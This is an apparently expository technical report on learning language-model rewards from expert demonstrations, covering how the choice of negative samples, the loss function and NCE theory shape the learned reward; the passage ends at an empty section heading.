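# Choosing Negative Samples When Learning a Reward from Demonstrations

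## How demonstrations and model outputs become a reward

Learning a reward from demonstrations is a way to train language models using expert answers as good examples and a model's answers as bad ones. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, and its score becomes the reward, the number that further training is meant to increase. Nobody has to compare answers by hand or write a program to check them, so the method suits tasks such as writing grant abstracts or giving medical advice, where good answers are easier to collect than to grade. The choice of where the bad answers come from affects what the reward measures.

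The text a language model receives is a prompt, $x$, and the text it returns is an answer, $y$. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives $\pi(y \mid x)$, the chance that the model gives that answer to that prompt. The model is therefore a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that picks actions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training with a reward as reshaping the model's probability distribution over answers.

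### What imitation leaves out

The usual thing to do with demonstrations, which may come from a person or from a stronger model, is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Training raises the probability of each next token the expert wrote, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+)}\big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)\big],$$

where $y^+$ is the demonstration. This works well for format and phrasing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends it as a first step and then points to its limit: imitation covers whatever someone can demonstrate, and misses what people can only judge. The formula contains $y^+$ and nothing else. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the demonstrations must lower something, but the loss never specifies what.

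Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the consequence. They fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on up to 6,615 correct answers to school science questions, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 60% to 66%. Training made the right answers more likely but did little to make the most tempting wrong ones less likely. When they also trained a second copy on wrong answers and ranked each option by the difference between the two copies' log-likelihoods, accuracy reached 81%. However, the test's own options supplied labelled wrong answers, which a set of demonstrations does not contain.

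The lack of negative samples is a worse problem when learning a reward, because a classifier that sees only demonstrations can reach the lowest possible loss by labeling every answer good. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as the special case in which every example has a reward of +1, but a reward function that gives every answer +1 can't rank answers.

To create the missing class, a model answers a prompt that already has a demonstration, and its answer, $y^-$, is labeled as the bad one. This answer is called a negative, the model that wrote it is the negative generator, and the demonstration and the negative form a contrast pair. For example, in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts, had a smaller model answer each prompt eight times, and paired each of the eight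 answers with the one from GPT-5-Chat. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the classifier can't separate them by topic.

A contrast pair looks like the preference data behind most chat models, but nobody compares the two answers to label it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which human labellers read two answers from the same model and pick the better one. The label in a contrast pair instead records who wrote each answer, and the method assumes that the expert's is better. That assumption is often right, but when the model's answer is just as good, the label is wrong and training still uses it.

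### Two losses

The classifier, or discriminator, is often a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number, $s(x,y)$. Researchers train it with one of two losses. Binary cross-entropy judges each answer by itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s(x,y^+)) + \log\big(1-\sigma(s(x,y^-))\big)\big].$$

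Here $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ squeezes the score into a probability $D$ that the answer is a demonstration. The loss asks every demonstration to score far above zero and every negative far below it, on one scale for all prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons, asks for less:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

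Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the demonstration only has to outscore the negative from its own pair. If the two score 5 and 3, the loss is about 0.13, the same as for scores of 1 and −1, because the difference is 2 both times. Cross-entropy is about 3.06 in the first case and 0.63 in the second, because a negative that scores 3 is above the classification threshold of 0.

Ye and colleagues tried both Bradley–Terry and cross-entropy losses on a student model with three billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. On their main test set, Bradley–Terry training scored 48.9, cross-entropy 47.9 and plain fine-tuning 47.5, so most of the method's advantage came from the choice of loss. But this comparison covers one small model in one set-up, and cross-entropy does well elsewhere, including in the newest work on the subject, so it does little to settle which loss is better.

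Papers differ in how they turn the discriminator's score into a reward. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses the raw score, which equals $\log D - \log(1-D)$. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses $\log D$, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses $D$ itself. For a given discriminator, all three rank answers in the same order, but they differ in how much the reward increases when an already convincing answer becomes more convincing. With the raw score the increase never tapers off, while with $D$ it nearly vanishes near 1. Bou and colleagues chose $D$ because it made training more stable. In the ideal case, the raw score tends toward the log of the density ratio, where the ratio is how much likelier the answer is under the demonstrations than under the negative generator.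 The next section derives this result.

### Putting the reward to work

The easiest way to use the reward is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward scores them, and the user gets the top one.

Wiliński and colleagues trained discriminators on eight measured features of an answer to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from the answers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. On held-out data, a random demonstration outscored a random model answer 83% of the time for answers addressed to adults and 91% for those addressed to children. But when the discriminators picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, a judge model preferred the pick to a random other candidate in only 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties. They suspect the 16 candidates were too alike for selection to help much. Selection also differs from the task the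 discriminators were trained on, because it compares the model's answers with each other rather than with the expert's.

Reinforcement learning uses the reward to change the policy itself. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood when this stage began, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty holds the policy near the answers on which the reward is accurate, and stops it collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. Without enough restraint the policy may drift to answers that the classifier overrates, very long ones being the best-documented case. The objective has an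 exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is thus the reference policy with every answer reweighted by its reward. Take two answers that the reference finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the better one ends up about 7 times as likely, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times. At the low setting, small errors in the reward turn into enormous errors in the policy.

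Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, since it sums over every possible answer, so training approaches the solution by trial and error. The usual algorithm in this literature is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and credits each one with its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean also cancels any constant added to the rewards of all answers to one prompt, which is useful because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves that constant undetermined.

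### A reward without a reward model

The same solution also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

Any policy, then, implies a reward for which it would be the best response. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry loss (it would stay in cross-entropy, which depends on absolute scores). Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, puts what remains in place of the score and trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ directly:

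$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The log-likelihood ratio times $\beta$ is the implicit reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made an answer twenty times as likely as it is under the reference policy, the implicit reward is about 0.3. A discriminator's separate score is an explicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues intended DPO for human preferences, but its loss doesn't require them. Wiliński and colleagues point out that DPO and a discriminator can learn from the same expert-versus-model pairs.

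The two kinds of reward learn different things from the same data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both on one preference dataset, with the same loss and the same six starting models. The implicit rewards depended more on the particular tokens in an answer. They were less accurate at ranking paraphrased or translated answers, and often at ranking ordinary test data, but were as accurate or more so when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The study's preference pairs didn't set an expert's answer against a model's. Dependence on particular tokens probably does more harm with contrast pairs, which do, because an expert and a model tend to differ in wording before they differ in anything that matters.

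### One prompt and three negatives

Suppose the prompt asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter. An invented expert answer and three candidate negatives follow. The base model here can already chat but hasn't been trained on the demonstrations. The SFT model is the base model after fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

| Writer | Answer | What a classifier could use |
|---|---|---|
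| Expert | Staling is mostly starch, not drying. Starch slowly recrystallises after baking, fastest just above freezing. Leave the loaf out for a day or two, or freeze it. | |
| Base model | Great question! Bread goes stale in the fridge for several reasons: 1. Starch changes faster in the cold. 2. Moisture escapes. 3. Airflow dries the crust. I hope this helps! | The greeting, the numbered list, the sign-off |
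| SFT model | Staling is mostly drying. Cold air pulls water out of the crumb, so the loaf hardens sooner. Leave it out for a day or two, or freeze it. | The wrong mechanism, or small habits of wording |
| Much weaker model | Bread is stale because the fridge is cold and cold bread is stale bread in the fridge. | The repetition, the lack of any explanation |

A classifier can perfectly separate the expert's answer from the base model's without using any information about bread. A policy trained on the resulting reward would learn to drop the greeting and the list. The weak model's answer is bad in substance, but a preference for fluent sentences is enough to reject it, and a policy that already writes fluently would learn little from such a reward. Only the SFT model's answer has the same form as the expert's but gets the science wrong.

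A classifier can often tell which model wrote an answer from its wording alone, which weakens the apparent case for the SFT model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025), a classifier picked the source of an answer from among five commercial chat models with 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. It told the pretrained version of one Qwen model from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time, and told different sizes of the same model family apart 63% to 86% of the time. Among four open models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were asked for short answers, and to 91.4% when they were asked for plain text without formatting. Shuffling the words of each answer barely changed accuracy, so most of the signal came from the choice of words.

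Sun and van der Schaar argued in 2024 that fine-tuning brings the model's answers closer to the expert's in quality, but the two still write differently, so authorship accounts for more of the remaining detectable difference. On that view, the SFT model is the worst source of negatives to pair with demonstrations. Choosing a model to write the negatives therefore involves a tradeoff, because a stronger model removes the easy cues but also some of the difference in quality that the reward was supposed to capture.

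### Replacing the negatives

A trainer can also choose whether to fit the discriminator once and freeze it, or keep updating it with fresh negatives sampled from the policy as the policy improves. The second approach goes back to *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which used simulated physical control tasks such as humanoid walking. Its algorithm alternates between improving a classifier that separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's and making the learner's behaviour harder to tell apart from the expert's. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a classifier that separates real pictures from fake ones.

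Bou and colleagues argue for fresh negatives in language. They concede that a discriminator may begin with length, formatting and word choice, but argue that once the policy has copied those features, the discriminator has to find deeper differences between the demonstrations and the model's outputs. In the bread example, the greeting would stop distinguishing them first, and eventually only the starch would. They tested this by training a model to multiply four-digit numbers, with the discriminator's probability as the main reward, alongside a format check and a KL penalty. With large enough discriminators, the model matched one whose reward came from checking the product. A bare number leaves little room for style, so this test favors the argument and is weaker evidence for essays.

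A discriminator whose only negatives are the policy's latest answers may stop rejecting earlier ones, and the policy could then go back to them. A replay buffer addresses this by storing earlier contrast pairs, which the trainer mixes into each new round. Bou and colleagues left the buffer out of their basic recipe but added it as an optional stabiliser for their last task, which was to write grant abstracts from a title alone.

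## What the classifier learns from a given source of negatives

The classifier learns how much more common an answer is among the demonstrations than among the negatives. Two classifiers trained on the same demonstrations but with negatives from different models will therefore produce different rewards, even if both are perfect. A short calculation shows why. It also underlies noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), a statistical method from 2010 that learns a distribution by training a classifier to separate its samples from artificial noise.

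### The best possible score

Take a single prompt $x$. Write $p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the expert gives the answer $y$, and $q(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the negative generator does. Suppose the classifier has unlimited data and can give any score to any answer. Under cross-entropy, the part of the loss that involves one particular answer is

$$-\,p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)\,\log\sigma(s)\;-\;q(y\mid x)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big).$$

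Its derivative with respect to the score is $q\,\sigma(s) - p_{\text{demo}}\,(1-\sigma(s))$, which is zero when

$$\sigma(s^*) = \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)+q(y\mid x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s^*(x,y) = \log p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x).$$

If an answer makes up 6% of the demonstrations and 2% of the negatives, three quarters of its appearances are demonstrations. The best classifier gives it a probability of 0.75 and a score of log 3, or about 1.1.

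The Bradley–Terry loss compares two answers, $a$ and $b$. The pair can arise with $a$ as the demonstration and $b$ as the negative, which has probability $p_{\text{demo}}(a)\,q(b)$, or the other way round, with probability $p_{\text{demo}}(b)\,q(a)$. By the same reasoning as before, the best score difference is the log of the ratio between these two probabilities:

$$s^*(a)-s^*(b) = \log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(a)\,q(b)}{p_{\text{demo}}(b)\,q(a)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(b)}{q(b)}.$$

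This holds for every pair if $s^*(x,y) = \log p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x) + c(x)$. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* for a finite set of answers, each with nonzero probability under both models, and a classifier that can assign any scores. The constant $c(x)$ can be any number because it cancels in every difference, and GRPO removes it.

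Because of the term $-\log q$, an answer can score high by being rare among the negatives. Suppose the expert gives a good answer one time in five and a fluent but wrong one once in a thousand. A very weak generator writes the good answer once in a thousand tries and the wrong one, which is too fluent for it, once in a million. The good answer then scores log 200, or 5.3, and the wrong one scores log 1000, or 6.9. With the same expert but negatives from a model that writes each answer 5% of the time, the scores are 1.4 and −3.9, so the good answer now ranks higher.

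Real classifiers don't detect every difference between answers. A classifier that detects only one feature, such as whether an answer opens with a greeting, can at best learn the log ratio for that feature. Suppose the expert greets the user in 2% of answers and the base model in 80%. An answer without a greeting then scores log(0.98/0.20), about 1.6, and an answer with one scores log(0.02/0.80), about −3.7. If we start the policy from the base model and treat this reward as the full log ratio between the expert and the base model, the policy will learn to greet users in 2% of answers and change nothing else.

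### Three answers and three generators

The policy that results from a perfect classifier follows from putting its score into the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference policy generated the negatives and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $q$ cancel, and the best policy is the demonstration distribution. With negatives from any other generator, the two terms don't fully cancel, so the best policy differs from the demonstration distribution.

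The following example is invented, and its calculation was done for this report. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The expert gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The base model, which is also the reference policy, gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The coefficient $\beta$ is 1.

| Negative generator | Its probabilities (A, B, C) | Scores (A, B, C) | Resulting policy (A, B, C) |
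|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.10, 0, −1.61 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Weaker model | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.79, 0, −1.79 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 |
| SFT model | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.18, 0, −0.69 | 0.30, 0.38, 0.32 |

The policy overshoots the expert when the negatives come from the weaker model, because the reward covers the whole difference between the weaker model and the expert, but the policy starts from the base model, which is already closer to the expert. With the SFT model's negatives, the reward covers only the small difference that remains after fine-tuning. The base model is further from the expert than that, so the policy undershoots and ends up giving B more often than A.

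The formula requires the negatives to come from the same model as the reference policy, so the base model isn't always the right generator. If the SFT model generates the negatives and is also the reference, the policy again matches the demonstrations exactly. If reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model and uses it as the reference, but the negatives still come from the base model, the policy overshoots to about 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02. Training DPO on contrast pairs has the same optimum in each case, since its implicit reward fits the same log ratio.

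Changing $\beta$ can't correct a mismatch between the negatives and the reference model. With SFT negatives and the base model as reference, the right ratio of A to B requires a $\beta$ of about 0.17, while the right ratio of B to C requires about 0.43. Adding $\log q - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the score corrects the mismatch directly. This requires computing probabilities under both models, which is possible when their weights are available, and the corrected score still includes any error in the classifier.

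With all three generators in the table, the scores put the answers in the same order. But suppose fine-tuning went too far and the SFT model now gives A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The scores become −0.15, 0.41 and 0. The expert's favourite answer now scores lowest because the SFT model gives it slightly more often than the expert does. The reward makes sense as a correction to that SFT model, but it would work very badly for picking the best of several answers.

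Actual training departs from the exact solution. Trainers usually set $\beta$ well below 1, which exaggerates every difference in reward. With base negatives and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact optimum gives A more than 99.99% of the time. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the overall scale of the rewards but not their spacing, so some of the distortion remains. In a group with one copy of each answer, B gets a credit of 0.15 with base negatives, 0 with the weaker model's negatives and 0.45 with the SFT model's.

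Replacing the negatives as the policy improves changes the problem, because $q$ is now the policy itself. Suppose each round trains the policy all the way to its optimum, with the base model as a fixed reference and $\beta = 1$. After the first round the policy matches the demonstrations. In the second round the negatives look just like the demonstrations, so every answer scores 0, and the KL penalty drags the policy back to the base model. The third round repeats the first. With small steps and a classifier that keeps up, the policy instead settles where the pull toward the demonstrations balances the penalty, at

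$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

In the example, that is about 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26 for $\beta = 1$, and 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12 for $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ brings the policy closer to the expert when the negatives are fresh, though it ruins the policy when the reward is frozen. If some of the negatives come from earlier policies, $q$ is a mixture of old and new policies, and the reward is the log ratio to that mixture.

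### What the noise was for

NCE uses the same classifier for another purpose. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, wanted to fit models that assign every possible data point a positive number but whose numbers don't sum to one. Dividing by the sum would turn them into probabilities, but the sum is often impossible to compute. Gutmann and Hyvärinen treated the logarithm of the missing factor as one more parameter to learn, and trained a classifier to tell real data from noise that they generated themselves. The classifier's score had a prescribed form,

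$$s(u) = \log p_\theta(u) - \log q(u),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model being fitted and $q$ is a noise distribution with a known formula, such as a Gaussian. Since the best score is $\log p_{\text{data}} - \log q$, and $\log q$ is already in place, the classifier can only reach it if $p_\theta$ equals the data distribution. The noise drops out of the result.

A reward model usually has no such structure. A separate network outputs $s$ directly and doesn't receive the generator's probabilities for its answers, so $-\log q$ stays in the reward. This is the main reason why advice about noise from the NCE literature can't be applied directly to negatives. One exception is *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses an implicit reward that explicitly subtracts the negative generator's log-probability, as NCE does.

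The difference is clearest when the negatives are indistinguishable from the data. These negatives are good noise for NCE because the best score is then 0 everywhere, which implies that $p_\theta$ equals the known distribution $q$. A separate reward network trained with the same negatives learns to give every answer the same score, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) proved that the objective has one optimum, the true data distribution, if the data are unlimited, the model is unrestricted, and the noise can produce anything that the data can. They also proved that with a finite number of parameters, the estimate converges to the right values as the sample grows, if the noise meets the same condition, the model family contains the true distribution,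 the average loss converges uniformly, and the data carry enough information to determine every parameter.

The support condition, that the noise must be able to produce whatever the data can, can fail in practice even for language models, which give every token some probability. Many sampling methods cut off unlikely tokens, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion won't appear in any realistic set of negatives. If some kind of answer appears only among the demonstrations, the classifier can raise the score of such answers without limit and without being penalized. A reward must also be accurate on answers the policy will write later in training, which the theorem doesn't cover. If those answers resemble neither the demonstrations nor the negatives, their scores are unreliable.

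Gutmann and Hyvärinen also calculated how the error depends on the noise. If the model already sums to one and the noise is drawn from the data distribution, the estimate's variance is $1 + 1/\nu$ times the theoretical minimum, where $\nu$ is the number of noise samples per data point. The variance is therefore twice the minimum with equal amounts of noise and data, and 1.1 times the minimum when there is ten times as much noise as data. As $\nu$ grows without limit, the choice of noise stops mattering, and NCE becomes as accurate as maximum likelihood, the standard method it replaces.

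On this basis they recommended noise that has a known formula for its log-density, is easy to sample, resembles the data in some respect (for example in its correlations), and is as plentiful as the computing budget allows. For answers to a prompt, an open language model meets the first two conditions, but a closed one that returns only text fails the first. The advice to use as much noise as possible carries over only in part. Extra negatives make the estimate of $\log p_{\text{demo}} - \log q$ more precise, but that quantity still depends on $q$, so adding negatives from the wrong generator would still teach the wrong reward.

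### Why the best noise is not a copy of the data

*The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) tested whether the noise should resemble the data as closely as possible and found that it should not, even for NCE. Gutmann and Hyvärinen had partly supported the idea, which seems natural because a harder classification task should teach the classifier more.

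One study fixed the total number of real and noise samples and looked for the noise distribution that gives the smallest error in the estimated parameters when that total is large. The models were simple Gaussians with one unknown parameter, either the mean, the variance or a correlation. For estimating a variance with equal amounts of noise and data, the best Gaussian noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data. For estimating a mean, the best noise was centred a fixed distance to one side of the data's mean.

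Without the restriction to Gaussian noise, Chehab and colleagues derived a formula for two limiting cases, when the noise is almost identical to the data and when nearly all the samples are noise. In both, the best noise is

$$q^{\text{opt}}(u)\;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}(u)\,\big\|\,I^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(u)\,\big\|,$$

with the gradient taken at the true parameters. The gradient measures how much the probability of $u$ would change if the parameters changed slightly, and $I$, the Fisher information matrix, puts the parameters on a common scale. The noise should therefore sit where data are plentiful and where small changes in the model would show. For a Gaussian with unknown variance, this means putting no noise at all exactly one standard deviation from the centre, because the density there hardly changes when the variance does.

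The best proportion of noise was exactly one half when the noise matched the data, and usually lower otherwise. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) likewise establishes the one-half result only for noise that matches the data, and finds that the noise formula remains useful at other proportions.

None of these numbers applies to language models. The proofs assume normalised models that contain the true distribution and samples large enough for asymptotic formulas, and the best noise depends on the data distribution being estimated. More importantly, Chehab and colleagues minimised the error in a density, while a reward has to rank the policy's own outputs. The idea of choosing negatives that show the differences one wants to learn, as the SFT model's answer does in the bread example, carries over only by analogy. No theorem shows that such negatives minimise ranking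 errors.

### When the negatives are too easy

Poor noise does more harm when it is far from the data. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that a classifier could separate two distributions almost perfectly and still estimate their ratio badly. They called this the density-chasm problem, and it appeared in their experiments once the KL divergence between the distributions exceeded about 20 nats.

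An experiment to find the cause used a very narrow Gaussian, a very wide one, and a classifier with a single adjustable parameter. The classifier could represent the exact answer, and searching over a grid of parameter values ruled out optimisation problems. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimate was still far off, and increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. Too few samples are therefore enough to cause the problem, even when everything else is ideal.

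Large divergences are hard to avoid in text, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. If the expert and the negative generator differ by an average of only 0.1 nats per token, the divergence over a 300-token answer is 30 nats. The threshold of 20 nats came from Gaussians, images and similar data, so it isn't a limit for text. But a discriminator that almost always identifies the source of an answer, as classifiers of chat models' outputs tend to, may still estimate the size of the ratio very poorly.

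How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. An error that scales all the scores equally doesn't change their order, and GRPO removes it. The greater danger is that many classifiers fit the data equally well. One that relies on the greeting and one that relies on the science of starch can both reach almost zero loss on base-model negatives, so the data barely distinguish them. But they would score the policy's answers differently once the policy stopped greeting people.

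Rhodes and colleagues repaired the estimate by breaking the gap into steps. They built a chain of intermediate datasets between the data distribution $p_0$ and the noise $p_m$, trained one classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiplied the ratios:

$$\frac{p_0(u)}{p_m(u)} = \frac{p_0(u)}{p_1(u)}\cdot\frac{p_1(u)}{p_2(u)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(u)}{p_m(u)}.$$

On the two Gaussians, the chain of classifiers was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. In a harder test with 320 dimensions, it tracked divergences of up to 80 nats, while the single classifier failed above 20. On images of handwritten digits with Gaussian noise, the chain lowered one estimate of the average number of bits needed to encode a pixel from 2.01 to 1.35. It added little when the noise came from a neural network that already modelled the digits well, reaching 1.09 bits compared with 1.10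 for the single classifier.

For continuous data, Rhodes and colleagues made the intermediate samples by blending a data point with a noise point. For discrete data, they combined components from each, which worked on grids of characters. Applied to text, this method would join the start of one answer to the end of another, and a classifier could succeed just by detecting the join. Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, or the policies from successive rounds of training, seem more natural as intermediate samples for text, although Rhodes and colleagues didn't try them.

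*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) points out that a chain gives the full ratio only as a product, so each intermediate ratio adds its own estimation error. Refreshing the negatives doesn't build a chain, because each round's discriminator compares the demonstrations with that round's policy. The newest discriminator has learned only the last small ratio, from the latest policy to the demonstrations, which is the right reward for correcting that policy. Adding up the scores from all the rounds would count parts of the gap several times. To score answers relative to the original base model, a trainer would also need a classifier for each pair of successive policies, and would add their scores to the newest discriminator's.

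In *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) identified a second problem, which more data would not have solved. They assumed infinite data and studied how long training takes. They again used a simple test case: two one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and means a distance $R$ apart, with the NCE model starting at the noise distribution. The loss begins at log 2, about 0.69, and its minimum is roughly $e^{-R^2/8}$. The loss is so flat near the minimum that a model can come very close to the minimum loss and still have the wrong mean.

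They proved that the number of steps gradient descent takes with ordinary step sizes grows exponentially with $R^2$. Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, also takes exponentially many steps at its usual step sizes. The KL divergence between these Gaussians is $R^2/2$, so a divergence of 20 nats corresponds to a minimum loss on the order of 0.007, and 50 nats to a few millionths. *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* (Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats poor noise as a threat to both statistical and computational efficiency.

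Two changes helped. Normalised gradient descent divides each gradient by its length so that the steps don't shrink as the loss flattens. Liu and colleagues proved that this avoids the exponential slowdown for the two Gaussians. They also replaced the logarithmic loss with an exponential one to get a guarantee for exponential families, a broader class, again under assumptions about how smoothly the distributions vary. On images of digits, normalised steps converged much faster than ordinary ones with either loss. The exponential loss is most needed when the data and the noise are far apart, but it could be numerically unstable in that case.

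The exponential slowdown may not carry over to reward models, because language-model training commonly uses Adam, an optimiser that also rescales gradients, and a neural network's loss surface is very different from that of two Gaussians. The underlying mechanism still applies. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score difference. Once the greeting alone puts the expert 10 points ahead, that factor is about 0.00005, and the classifier learns almost nothing more about starch from the pair. Rescaling the gradient can speed up training, but it provides no information about which of two equally successful features the classifier should use.

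### Cross-entropy or Bradley–Terry

The two losses have the same ideal score, up to a constant that depends on the prompt, but they can lead to different learned scores when the classifier isn't flexible enough to reach that ideal. In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) studied models $p(y\mid x) = e^{s(x,y)}/Z(x)$, where each prompt has its own normalising sum $Z(x)$. They compared a binary cross-entropy loss with a ranking loss, which trains the model to pick the true answer from a set containing it and $K$ negatives. With $K=1$, the ranking loss is the Bradley–Terry loss.

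Both versions subtract the log-probability of the noise from the score, as in the original NCE. Ma and Collins proved that, for any $K$, the ranking loss finds the right distribution as data grow, provided that the model can represent that distribution and that its score function and parameters meet standard continuity conditions. For the binary loss, the model must also be able to make $Z(x)$ the same for every prompt. Otherwise, an error in a prompt's overall score level distorts the relative scores of its answers.

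In one example with two prompts and two answers, three of the four prompt–answer combinations had to share one score, and the true sums for the two prompts were 4 and 6. For the first prompt, the true odds of the first answer against the second were 1 to 3. Even with unlimited data, the binary loss gave odds of 3 to 7, a probability of 30% instead of 25% for the first answer, because it had only one constant for both sums. The ranking loss doesn't use these constants, so it gets the odds right.

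The binary loss nevertheless did well in practice. Ma and Collins trained small recurrent language models on newspaper text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. With 1,600 negatives per word, the smallest model reached 104.8 with the binary loss and 110.6 with the ranking loss. The largest reached 75.9 and 77.5. The networks were apparently flexible enough to keep $Z(x)$ nearly constant without a penalty. When Ma and Collins added one that pushed $Z(x)$ toward 1, the ranking loss improved to 75.0 on the largest model and moved ahead of the binary loss on two of the three sizes.

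Today's discriminators are much larger than those networks and read the whole prompt, so they can probably learn each prompt's overall level too. This makes cross-entropy's inconsistency less of a concern for rewards than the proof might suggest. The Bradley–Terry loss still has the advantage of teaching the classifier only the differences between answers to the same prompt, which are all that GRPO uses. It also works better when a prompt's negatives are all unusually good or bad, since the classifier doesn't have to account for the overall level.

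The choice of loss limits how a trainer can use the score afterwards. Bradley–Terry scores can't be compared across prompts, so they can't be used to discard the worst answers across a dataset. It is also unsafe to convert such a score into a probability $D$ and use that as the reward. Two answers that score 0 and 1 get probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, but the probabilities become 0.993 and 0.998, so the difference in reward nearly disappears. Whether this happens on a given prompt depends on a constant that Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine. A reward based on $D$ therefore needs cross-entropy, which fixes that constant.

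## Base-model or fine-tuned-model negatives: the Inverse-RLignment experiment

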